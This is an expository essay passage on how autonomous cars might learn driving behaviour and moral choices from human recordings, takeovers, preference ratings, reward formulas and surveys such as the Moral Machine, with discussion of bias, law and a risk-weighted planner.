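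So taking the most probable action removes the bias in some situations and makes it total in others. Very few people in the Austin data fit the man's description, so the 57% figure is an extrapolation. But the same thing would happen wherever drivers stop for most people in one group and fewer than half in another.

### Broken rules

Some recordings show plain violations. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from NAVSIM, the public benchmark that the DriveDPO team also used. A driver in Singapore travels the wrong way in the opposite lane, and another in Las Vegas turns left through a red light. The paper also collects the test scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 out of 100 on NAVSIM's updated driving score. In those scenes, drivers averaged 70.4 out of 100 for obeying traffic lights and 46.2 for keeping to their lane.

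A driver who has to leave the lane to get round a parked van can get a low score without driving badly. NAVSIM's updated score has a "human filter" that can disregard any component on which the human driver scored zero. This is sensible when the rule doesn't suit the scene, but it could also remove the penalty for running a red light if the human driver ran it too.

Rolling through a stop sign is illegal, but many drivers think it harmless. A 2020 version of Tesla's software introduced a rolling-stop function, which Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes as a way to travel through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, lists seven conditions for its use. Among other things, the driver had to enable it in the settings, the car had to detect no moving cars,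 pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be good, and every road entering the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Most US states require a full stop at a stop sign, according to The Drive. Consumer Reports says Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 to discuss its rolling-stop function. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla's letter to owners, called the function a safety defect that might increase the risk of a collision. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to stop completely.

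Engineers wrote the rolling stop as an option and decided when it would apply; a network had not learned it from drivers. The recall shows that the regulator did not accept this common human habit from a machine, even when the software detected nobody nearby. A car that learned from recordings could easily acquire the same habit if most drivers had it. The regulator would then have no list of conditions to read and would have to discover the habit by watching the car.

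### What drivers do and what they should do

In the 18th century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Even if most drivers roll through empty stop signs, it doesn't follow that an autonomous car should do the same without a further premise, such as that most drivers are right about stop signs. Counting drivers cannot establish that premise, even if it is true, because the count would be the same if most of them were wrong.

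Frequency still matters, because what people do sometimes helps settle what one should do, most obviously which side of the road to drive on. A car that stopped where no other driver would might get hit from behind. In such cases, the missing premise is that it is usually safer to do what others on the road expect. Nobody could defend a similar premise for yielding less often to people with dark skin.

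Elluswamy's argument also assumes that people's behaviour reflects their values. Bhat said of the Austin results that "implicitly, some lives seem to be valued less". Many of those drivers would probably say, sincerely, that everyone has the same right to cross, and would be dismayed to see their own figures. A network trained to imitate them would learn from how they drove rather than from what they believe about the right to cross.

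As in the puddle example, recordings leave out the driver's reasons. Whether a driver was in a hurry or never saw the pedestrian, the training data show only a car that did not brake. The Austin team has the same problem with pedestrians. It has built a virtual-reality intersection so that it can ask people why they crossed when they did, but this will not help explain what drivers do.

Driving data doesn't record harms that could have happened but didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that rolling through a stop sign causes a crash once in 200,000 times. A set of 10,000 recorded rolling stops then has about a 95% chance of containing no crash, in which case every stop will look like a success. Or suppose pedestrians on some street have learned that drivers never stop, so they wait on the kerb until the road is clear. The recordings will show smooth traffic and nobody in danger, even though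 drivers may be routinely failing to yield.

### Filtering the recordings

The obvious remedy is to remove the bad examples before training. An engineer writes a test, such as whether the car crossed the stop line while the light was red. A program applies the test to every recording, and the network trains only on the recordings that pass. This should work well for red lights, because the law is clear and the test is simple.

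Bad habits at stop signs are harder to filter out. Suppose that drivers rolled through in 900 of 1,000 recorded approaches and stopped fully in 100. Filtering out the rolling stops leaves only those 100, and in perhaps 80 of them the driver stopped because another car was coming. The network then has only 20 examples of stopping at an empty intersection, so it may learn that the other car is the reason to stop. The company can make up the shortage by paying test drivers to stop fully every time, but then the network is learning a rule that the company gave to its drivers.

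Unequal treatment is harder still to filter out, because a single clip of a driver failing to stop doesn't show whether the driver would have stopped for a pedestrian with a different skin color. Engineers could delete all 368 failures to yield from the Austin data, but the remaining drivers might still brake later for some pedestrians, or come closer to them, depending on their skin color. To remove those differences, someone would have to label each pedestrian's appearance, as the research assistants did, and weight the examples until appearance no longer helped to predict what the driver did.

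Deleting every failure to yield also assumes that the driver should always have yielded. Texas law requires drivers to take due care even towards people crossing illegally. But someone who steps out unexpectedly leaves a driver less time to react, and some of the 40 or so failures in such cases may have been unavoidable. Engineers have to decide which of these to keep, based on what they think a driver owes someone who is breaking the rules.

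### Learning from takeovers

A driver who overrides the software is objecting to something it did or was about to do. Takeovers therefore look like a source of moral correction that nobody has to write down, and cars in service produce many takeovers.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, used data from driver takeovers in production cars operating under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each car automatically saved the 30 seconds before and after a takeover, which produced 11,162 usable segments. Imitation, the simplest way to learn from these segments, can teach a network bad habits. Drivers often step in late, so the recording shows a car heading for trouble and then a sudden correction, and a network that copies it will learn to react late. Drivers also step in when the car's plan was reasonable, and copying those cases can train a good manoeuvre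 out of the network.

To correct this, the software generates alternative paths for each moment shortly before a takeover. Five shift the human's correction earlier, by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and the rest are the car's own 32 plans and random variations on them. A second network then learns to score the paths, partly from which one comes closest to what actually happened, and partly from a penalty for scoring the path that led to the takeover well compared with the alternatives. If an alternative outscores the recorded path by a set margin, it replaces that path as the example the driving network copies. In a sample of the training data, the software replaced about 34% of the examples from the six seconds before a takeover.

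The researchers tested the result in 587 simulated scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original network got through 70.9% of them, direct imitation of the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and the new method reached 81.6%. In one scene the original network braked too gently for a pedestrian and hit them, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder and stopped in time. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the original network at handling cars that cut in, and at getting round an obstacle with traffic coming the other way. The new method improved on both, but it succeeded in only 51% of the obstacle scenes, the ones most like Elluswamy's puddle.

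This is good evidence that takeovers can make a car crash less often, at least in simulation, but much weaker evidence about values. To count as a success, the car had to produce a valid path and avoid hitting anything, including kerbs. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, and another third concerned lane changes, so many of those drivers were presumably just trying to reach their destinations.

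Suppose drivers take over from the software 100 times behind cyclists, 15 times because the car was getting too close and 85 times because they were tired of waiting. A method that treats the path before each takeover as undesirable will get far more evidence against waiting than against passing too closely. The retrained car might then pass cyclists sooner and with less room, and a test that only counts collisions would not detect the change. Other drivers take over from habit, such as at a junction where an older version of the software once made a mistake. Engineers could ask drivers why they took over, and some of the answers would help. But the answers would come only from people inside the car, because cyclists can't take over.

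### Turning choices into scores

A takeover can also count as a choice between two options, what the car was going to do and what the driver did instead. Preference learning uses choices like this to work out a score for each option. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax choice model with only two options:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

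where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores. If 80 out of 100 people prefer a wide pass to a close one, the wide pass must score $\ln(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ higher, because $\sigma(1.39)=0.8$. The same formula works for any pair that people can compare, whether two ways of passing a cyclist or two outcomes of a crash dilemma.

The model puts everyone's choices on a single scale, so the score is 1.39 whether the 80% comes from 100 people who would each choose the wide pass four times in five, or from 80 people who always want it and 20 who never do. An engineer would surely want to know about the second case if the 20 were the cyclists.

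*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) applies this idea to takeovers in a driving simulator. The software shows a human supervisor a line of dots marking where the car will go over the next second without intervention. If the dots lead to a crash, the supervisor takes over with a gamepad. The software then assumes that the supervisor would prefer the same correction at each of the next few predicted positions. A single takeover therefore provides several comparisons, including some in dangerous positions that the car never reached. The training formula replaces $r$ with a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the driving network gives to each action. Training makes the human's action more probable and the car's less so.

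After 10,000 steps of driving, 2,900 of them by the human, the car reached its destination in 76% of test runs, compared with 46% for the best rival method and 95% for the human expert. Predicting four positions worked best in the driving simulator. With too few, the network gets little information about the danger ahead, and with too many, the correction no longer fits the situation.

Cai and colleagues state that they assume the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. That is reasonable for avoiding obstacles in a simulator, but on a real road the supervisor may be one of the drivers who stop less readily for some pedestrians than for others. The method would then spread that driver's bias to several more positions with every takeover.

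Another option is to ask people who aren't driving to judge possible paths. For the Waymo Open End-to-End Driving Dataset, human raters scored three paths in each scene from 0 to 10. Raters can take their time, so their judgements should be better than a driver's reflexes, but they are expensive. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of them at Waymo, tested a cheaper substitute in *VL-DPO*. Their driving network proposes 12 paths for each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both images and text, receives camera images, drawings of the paths from above, and the car's speed and route. It works through questions about the scene and its risks, then picks the best path. Training on comparisons between that path and each of the other 11 makes the network give it a higher probability relative to the rest.

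The original network's paths had an average rating of 7.29. Training on the path that human raters scored highest in each scene raised the average to 7.84, and adding Gemini's comparisons raised it to 8.16, about 12% above the original. Most of the gain therefore came from examples that people had already judged to be good. Adding the human raters' comparisons instead of Gemini's gave 8.01. The researchers think Gemini's comparisons worked better because there were more of them, 11 per scene against 3. Without the top-rated paths, Gemini's comparisons raised the average only to 7.44 and moved the car's paths further from the ones people preferred.

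The rating measures agreement with the raters, so it can't reveal a mistake that the raters share. One of the researchers' illustrations shows a pedestrian crossing illegally who has nearly reached the other side. The earlier versions of the network hold back, while the final one takes a path that the researchers describe as more efficient and human-like. That path may well be right in that scene. But in Austin, human drivers failed to yield in more than a third of encounters with people crossing illegally, so a path's being human-like is weak evidence that it is right.

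### Rewards in place of examples

Reinforcement learning can do without human judgement of particular scenes, because a formula scores whatever the car tries. Lian and colleagues used it to correct the bad driving they had found. Their software starts from a recorded human path and branches out into alternatives, such as going further left or slowing down. A simulator gives each alternative a reward $r_i$, and training raises or lowers its probability according to

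$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

which measures how much better it did than the other alternatives in the same scene. A path can therefore gain even if no human drove it.

In the scenes where humans had driven badly, the method raised the overall score from 50.0 to 60.8. Lane keeping improved from 46.2 to 66.5, and obedience to traffic lights from 70.4 to 77.5, about a quarter of the way to a perfect score. One measure of comfort got worse. Some of the overall gain was easy to get because the researchers had picked these scenes for the humans' low scores.

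Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*. Their network never learns what the human driver did in a scene. It chooses from a fixed menu of 16,384 paths, each four seconds long, and a formula scores every path on the menu in every scene. Training then follows the gradient

$$g=\sum_{a}\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

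where $\Psi(s,a)$ is the score of path $a$ in situation $s$, adjusted so that an average path gets zero. Paths with positive scores become more probable and paths with negative scores less so. Human driving still comes in indirectly, because the researchers built the menu by grouping recorded paths from another dataset.

On a benchmark of rare and dangerous scenes, this network scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar one that had learned from human examples. In ordinary scenes it scored 85.3, slightly below the 86.2 of the same design trained to imitate people. In one example, the network gave a cyclist more room than the human driver did.

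A formula like this handles the bias in the Austin recordings better than imitation does. It penalises a collision equally whoever the pedestrian is, so a car that detects everyone equally well has no incentive to treat them differently. But someone has to decide what else goes into the formula. When Li and colleagues rewarded only safety, the car drove timidly, scoring 63.3 for progress and 98.6 for avoiding collisions that were its fault. When they included progress and comfort, the progress score rose to 84.1 and the collision score fell to 97.8. The second car is far more useful, but its shortfall from a perfect collision score grew from 1.4 points to 2.2. The researchers chose weights that accept this trade-off, and they could not have determined from the recordings whether to accept it.

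The formula also omits some situations for which human drivers at least have habits. It has nine components: the five in the DriveDPO score, plus direction of travel, traffic lights, lane keeping and a second measure of comfort. None covers stop signs or yielding to pedestrians waiting to cross. A car trained on this reward alone would not be penalized for rolling through an empty all-way stop. It could also raise its progress score by driving past everyone waiting at a crosswalk, regardless of their appearance.

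## Training on people's answers to moral dilemmas

Somebody has to decide what goes into a reward formula, and some researchers have proposed asking the public. A survey can reach cyclists and pedestrians as well as drivers, it can cover situations that few drivers have met, and respondents have time to think. A car trained on the answers would follow what people say is right instead of what they do when driving.

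### What people approve of and what they would buy

People's answers depend a good deal on the details of the dilemma. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 1,928 US residents online between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In the first of their six surveys, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how cars ought to be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people saved.

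Respondents were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 out of 100 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them both to minimise casualties. Average support for legally requiring such sacrifices also stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when ten people would be saved. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one.

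Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want others to ride in cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but prefer a car that protects them for themselves. They warn that a law requiring cars to minimise casualties could lead to more deaths overall if it put people off a safer technology. They also note that they measured attitudes when the issue was new to the public, and that those attitudes might not last.

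Anyone who trains a car on people's opinions has to choose which answers to use. If engineers ask which outcome is more moral, the car will learn to sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but if they ask which car people would buy, it will learn to protect the passenger. Carmakers have an obvious reason to prefer the second question. The first seems to be the relevant one, since the second invites people to favour themselves, but this is a moral argument that cannot be derived from the survey data.

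### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then helped run a far larger survey. In 2018, *The Moral Machine Experiment*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, reported on 39.61 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on a website available in ten languages.

Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a driverless car is about to crash and must kill one of two groups of one to five characters. The 20 possible characters included a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested six comparisons, twice each: men with women, young with old, fit people with overweight people, high social status with low, humans with pets, and larger groups with smaller ones. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the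 pedestrians were crossing legally.

This random variation let the researchers isolate the effect of a single feature, because everything else evens out over millions of answers. They measured how much more often people spared a group with the feature than a group without it. People spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%, a difference of 0.49. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. Their preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people were weaker but clear.

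Among the 492,921 respondents who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to their answers. Where they lived mattered more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Respondents in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which contains Latin American countries, France and some French-influenced territories, had a stronger preference for sparing the young, and cared less than the others about sparing humans over pets. In countries with more unequal incomes, respondents tended to give more weight to social status (a rank correlation of 0.41).

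Opinions can contain the same kind of bias as driving. The Austin drivers yielded less often to people with signs of homelessness, and Moral Machine respondents were less inclined to spare homeless characters, even though they had no time limit and nothing to lose by being fair.

The researchers acknowledge that their respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries, and that they probably resemble the internet-connected people who are keenest on driverless cars. The researchers suggest that this makes the respondents a relevant group, as likely early customers, but such cars could also hit many people who will never buy one.

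The survey also assumes that the car knows for certain who everyone is and who will die. Bonnefon and colleagues had already raised a harder case, in which a car can avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive the crash than the motorcyclist is to survive being hit. Moral Machine answers can't settle that case, because in the survey whoever the car hits always dies.

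### A vote among 1.3 million models

Three of the survey's researchers also worked on a program that makes decisions based on the answers. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 Moral Machine respondents. They intended the program only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not dictate what to do.

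The program describes each possible outcome by a list $x$ of 23 numbers. They record how many of each character would die, the total, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. For each respondent it then looks for 23 weights, written $\beta$, that best explain that person's answers. The value of an outcome is the sum of its numbers multiplied by their weights, $\beta^{\top}x$, and the probability that the person prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $z$ is

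$$P(x \text{ preferred to } z)=\Phi\big(\beta^{\top}(x-z)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ turns a difference in value into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84%, and a difference of −3 gives about 0.1%. The model is a close relative of Bradley-Terry, with a slightly different curve.

A car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the program averages everybody's weights in advance:

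$$\bar\beta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

In an emergency, the car needs only to calculate $\bar\beta^{\top}x$ for each available outcome and choose the outcome with the highest value. In principle, it applies a voting rule to the preferences that the averaged model implies, and different rules often pick different winners from the same ballots. But Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with a single model of this kind, all the common rules choose the outcome with the highest value. The choice among these rules therefore makes no difference once the weights have been averaged, and the important choice is whether to average them.

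An example with invented weights shows one effect averaging can have. A car can either stay in its lane and kill one person crossing legally, or swerve and kill two people crossing illegally. Each of three voters assigns one weight to each death and another to killing someone who was crossing legally.

| | Per death | Victim crossing legally | Value of staying | Value of swerving | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
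| Voter 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | Stay |
| Voter 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | Stay |
| Voter 3 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −1.0 | Swerve |
| Average | −1.17 | −1.50 | −2.67 | −2.33 | Swerve |

If each voter gets one vote, the car stays in its lane by two votes to one and kills one person. If the program averages their weights instead, the car swerves and kills two, because voter 3's difference of 3 is larger than the others' combined difference of 2. In this model, a large difference means that a voter would give the same answer almost every time, so consistent voters have more influence than those who waver. Some would defend that because a vote ignores how strongly people feel, while others would say that a fanatic shouldn't outvote two moderate people. Noothigattu and colleagues chose averaging largely because it makes the calculation fast.

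To check how often this matters, they drew ballots from individual respondents' models, counted them, and compared the results with the averaged model's choices. In the example, counting ballots would also keep the car in its lane, because the three voters' average probability of preferring to stay is 56%. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same winner as the ballots in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Conflicts like the one in the table therefore seem to be uncommon, at least among dilemmas like the Moral Machine's.

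But those percentages compare two calculations that start from the same individual models, and each model was fitted to little data. The average respondent answered 14 dilemmas, but each model has 23 weights. With fewer answers than weights, very different sets of weights can explain the same answers. In a simulation with only ten weights and 20 voters, the models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter answered 30 questions, and 92.4% when each answered 100. Averaging over a million people will cancel some of these errors, but not those that are in the same direction for everyone.

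Because the program uses a simple sum, it also has to treat two deaths as exactly twice as bad as one, and it cannot learn that a respondent cares about illegal crossing by adults but not by children. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that a richer model would need new methods, and they hope to add ethical and legal principles later.

### The Ethical Decision Head

The voting program was never part of a car's driving policy. In August 2026, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues at Stony Brook University came closer to that role with *The Ethical Decision Head*. They trained a small neural network that would take over from the main driving software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right.

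The team wrote 200 scenarios and represented each as a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, the number of passengers, and the number of pedestrians in each of the three possible paths. A written codebook gave two "correct" answers for every scenario. The utilitarian answer was the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, on the view that a car must never use people as a means to an end, though many Kantians would not accept this as their position. Because the Kantian answer is always the same, a network can learn it without using any information about the scenario, so the team used it only to check that their software worked.

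Two people from a "general collegiate population", neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of actions and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. A Bradley-Terry model turned their choices into a score that made up 70% of the reward in training, and fixed safety rules made up the rest. The researchers trained the network on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40.

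After two million steps, the network's choices matched the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers trained the network directly on a fixed reward instead of human feedback, agreement peaked at 90.3%. They concluded that the raters had rewarded inaction and self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network had faithfully learned human ethics "as humans practice it".

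The results don't support this conclusion. Mbrice and colleagues say that two raters can only reveal what those two raters preferred. Bonnefon and colleagues, with a far larger sample, found that most people approved of minimising casualties when ten lives were at stake. The raters also judged descriptions of crashes rather than practising anything, and the 2016 surveys show that such judgements can differ greatly from what people want for themselves.

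The network probably did not learn even these two people's ethics. Swerving left was the utilitarian answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, staying on course in 60 and swerving right in 40. The trained network never swerved left. A program that always swerved left would have agreed with the codebook in half the scenarios, which is more often than the network did.

If the 40 test scenarios had the same mix as the full set, the casualty-minimising rule called for swerving left in 20 of them, and the network followed the rule in 17 of the other 20. People who dislike actively redirecting harm should object to swerving in either direction, but the network did swerve right. Unless the left-hand scenarios differed in some morally important way, a gap in training explains the network's results better than an ethical outlook does.

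The researchers' own explanation is consistent with this. During training, the score learned from the raters levelled off while the network's performance by the utilitarian standard kept falling. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the scoring model had picked up accidental features of a small set of choices instead of a general pattern. If the model fitted noise in the raters' choices, it can't be good evidence of a coherent human morality. To tell whether it learned noise or a real pattern, one would need to know how often the raters chose self-sacrifice, and whether the learned score predicted their choices in pairs it had not seen.

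The figure of 90.3% is puzzling too, because no number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage (36 would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%). Nor does any number out of the 160 training scenarios or the full 200. It may be an average over many rounds of training, in which case it isn't comparable with the 42.5% from the test. It is also a peak rather than a final result. At most, the comparison indicates that a network can learn to minimise casualties when rewarded for it, and that this way of adding human feedback made it worse at doing so.

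### Judging everyday driving

Crash dilemmas leave out most of driving, as Himmelreich complained. A group at North Carolina State University has tried to collect moral opinions about ordinary situations instead. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* (2023) describes seven virtual reality scenarios. In one, a parent driving a child to school is running late when a traffic light turns yellow.

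In the scenarios, a parent is driving a child to school. The scenarios vary the driver's character, what the driver does and what happens as a result, three things the researchers think people consider in a moral judgement. The parent is caring or abusive, stops at the light or speeds up to beat it, and gets the child to school on time or has a minor accident. This gives eight versions, and participants rate how moral the driver's behaviour is. The researchers intend the ratings as training data. One of them, Veljko Dubljević, told NC State in 2025 that such data are necessary for training cars to make moral decisions.

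For the first test, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, had 274 philosophers read two scenarios and rate how acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. Obeying the traffic rule raised the rating most, by 2.73 points on average. A good outcome raised it least, by 1.08 points, and good character fell in between. These effects came mostly from the school scenario. In the other scenario, about driving a cat to the vet, the three factors explained so little of the variation in ratings that the researchers dropped it from further analysis.

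*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, gave slightly adapted versions of both scenarios to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the scenarios as text, and the rest watched computer-generated videos. Those who watched the videos rated drivers who obeyed the rules higher on average (4.94) than drivers who broke them (3.28). Those who read the text did the reverse, giving drivers who broke the rules 5.17 and drivers who obeyed them 3.79. Outcomes strongly affected ratings of the text scenarios but hardly affected ratings of the videos.

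A network trained on the ratings of the videos would learn that stopping at the yellow light is better than speeding up, and one trained on the ratings of the written versions would learn the opposite, although the events are the same and trained ethicists supplied the ratings. The researchers suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the driver, or regarded the violation as minor. They can't tell which from this experiment, and the reversal contradicts the philosophers' ratings from a year earlier. Videos are closer to what a bystander sees on the road, which is some reason to trust them more, but whether a car stops at a yellow light shouldn't depend on the format of a question.

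Character had the most consistent effect, but it is hard to see how a car could use it. The software cannot detect whether the parent in the back seat is caring or abusive, and few people would want it to drive more considerately for nicer passengers. Cecchini and colleagues reply that a car's goals and driving style, such as how sharply it brakes, are roughly equivalent to character. That may be true, but their participants rated human drivers and said nothing about braking style. Pflanzer and colleagues raise a related problem with outcomes, which is that their participants knew whether an accident had happened, while a car has to act when only the risk is known. People may judge a driver who had an accident more harshly than one who took the same risk without having one, and a car shouldn't learn from that difference.

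In both studies, an ethicist's preferred moral theory did not change how much weight they gave to character, rules or outcomes. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that people could agree on how cars should behave. It suggests that engineers needn't settle the dispute between Kant and the utilitarians before deciding how a car should act at a yellow light. However, this finding alone doesn't show that the ethicists agreed with one another, because they could have disagreed for reasons unrelated to moral theory.

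### What a high score would mean

LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that matching people's answers to moral dilemmas would not show that a car was ethical, even if the car had been trained on millions of reliable answers and agreed with new respondents 99% of the time. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers, and it works when the correct answers are known, as with a photograph that shows an apple. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no clear answer and use them to find out what explains people's intuitions, as Foot did with the trolley. Scoring a car against the majority's answers therefore measures only how closely it agrees with the majority.

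Someone who thinks there are no moral facts beyond what people believe might reply that agreement with the majority is the best available standard. LaCroix accepts this reasoning, but he objects that researchers who measure social acceptance often present it as ethics, and that a company could use a good score to advertise its cars as ethical.

Noothigattu and colleagues first posted their proposal to automate decisions using Moral Machine data in September 2017, a year before the survey paper came out, and revised it in December 2018. LaCroix gets these dates wrong. He writes that the Moral Machine began as a description of people's preferences, and that some of its researchers proposed using the data to automate decisions a month after publishing it. If anything, the correct dates strengthen his point, because some of the team were planning to automate decisions well before they published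 the survey results.

However, he overstates the case against dilemmas. Some of the Moral Machine's questions are hardly dilemmas, because their answers are obvious. It doesn't take a complete moral theory to know that a car that killed three children to save a cat would be badly flawed. Such questions can expose a bad system, but passing them all doesn't show that a system is good, because it may still handle contested cases, or a cyclist on an ordinary road, in a way nobody could defend.

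### Preferences that the law rules out

Some popular preferences conflict with existing rules. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving published ethical guidelines. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life, which agrees with the Moral Machine's respondents. For unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A 2021 amendment to Germany's road traffic law made part of these guidelines binding by forbidding a car's software to weigh personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

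German law therefore prohibits programming vehicles to follow one of the survey's strongest preferences, for sparing the young, as well as its weaker preferences for sparing women, athletes and executives. The averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues contains a weight for each of these characters.

The objection also has a basis in European human rights law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and Article 14 forbids discrimination in how people enjoy the Convention's rights. If a government let cars systematically spare children at the expense of the old, it would be giving old people less protection because of their age. Majority support wouldn't answer the objection, since one purpose of such rights is to protect people from majorities. The UK Supreme Court rejected a related use of opinion as evidence in *Healthcare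 at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014). It held that nobody can establish what a "reasonable person" would have done by calling ordinary people as witnesses, because the standard is a legal one for the court to apply.

Another argument is that when a human driver faces a sudden dilemma, nobody knows in advance whom the driver will hit, so each person has some chance of surviving. A program that always spares the younger person leaves the older one with no chance. But the Austin data suggest that drivers don't give everyone equal chances. A program that always saves the larger group also leaves the smaller group with no chance, so anyone who relies on this argument must also reject saving five people instead of one. It seems better to count each person equally, whatever their age or status, which would still allow a program to save the larger group but not to favor executives.

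Awad and colleagues reply that their data should inform policy and not dictate it. They say that policymakers need not follow the public in sparing children, and that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for ethical policy. But officials who reject a preference this strong should be ready to explain why, and to face public anger when a car kills a child to spare an adult. People will also be reluctant to buy cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' rules abhorrent.

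That is a sensible use of a survey, but in the same paper the researchers also look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has settled them. If officials are free to overrule the preferences, a car shouldn't learn them directly from survey answers, because someone has to decide first which ones are acceptable.

An engineer could delete the voting program's weights for age, gender, fitness and status, and keep those for the number of victims and for whether they were crossing legally, but the car could still put some groups at greater risk. In Austin, people with visible signs of homelessness and people with dark skin were more likely than others to cross illegally. If the car gives less protection to anyone who crosses illegally, more of the risk will fall on those groups, even though its software has no weight for homelessness or skin color.

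## Putting written principles around a learned driver

Some engineers use hybrid designs, in which trained networks recognise nearby people and objects and predict their movements, while the engineers write down the priorities by which the car chooses between possible paths. The main attraction of these designs is that anyone can read the priorities and object to them.

### Risk for each person on each path

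Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that generates many candidate paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on everyone nearby. It picks the path with the lowest cost, follows it for one time step, then plans again. The risk to person $i$ on path $u$ is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, at the worst moment along the path:

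$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The probability comes from a neural network, which predicts a most likely path for each road user and a spread of positions around it. The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to American crash records. It estimates the chance of a serious injury from the masses, the speeds, the angle and the point of impact, and it treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from people in vehicles. Much depends on how abruptly the crash changes each party's speed. For a cyclist hit by a car, the change is

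$$\Delta v_{\text{cyclist}}=\frac{m_{\text{car}}}{m_{\text{car}}+m_{\text{cyclist}}}\;v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is how fast the two are moving relative to each other. Swapping the masses gives the change for the car. If a 1,600 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bike, the cyclist's speed changes by 16 times as much as the car's. The formula leaves out property damage, and also age and gender, which German law forbids a car to weigh in such cases.

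The planner then combines several principles into one cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B\,(J_B-J_R)+w_E\,J_E+w_M\,J_M$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved. Minimising only the average could put all the risk on one person, so $J_E$ adds the average difference in risk between pairs of people. $J_M$ is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. $J_R$ is a deduction for people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts.

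The planner has a maximum acceptable risk and may choose a path above it only if it has no better option. Its cost function includes comfort and progress only while an acceptable path exists.

### A choice that turns on one weight

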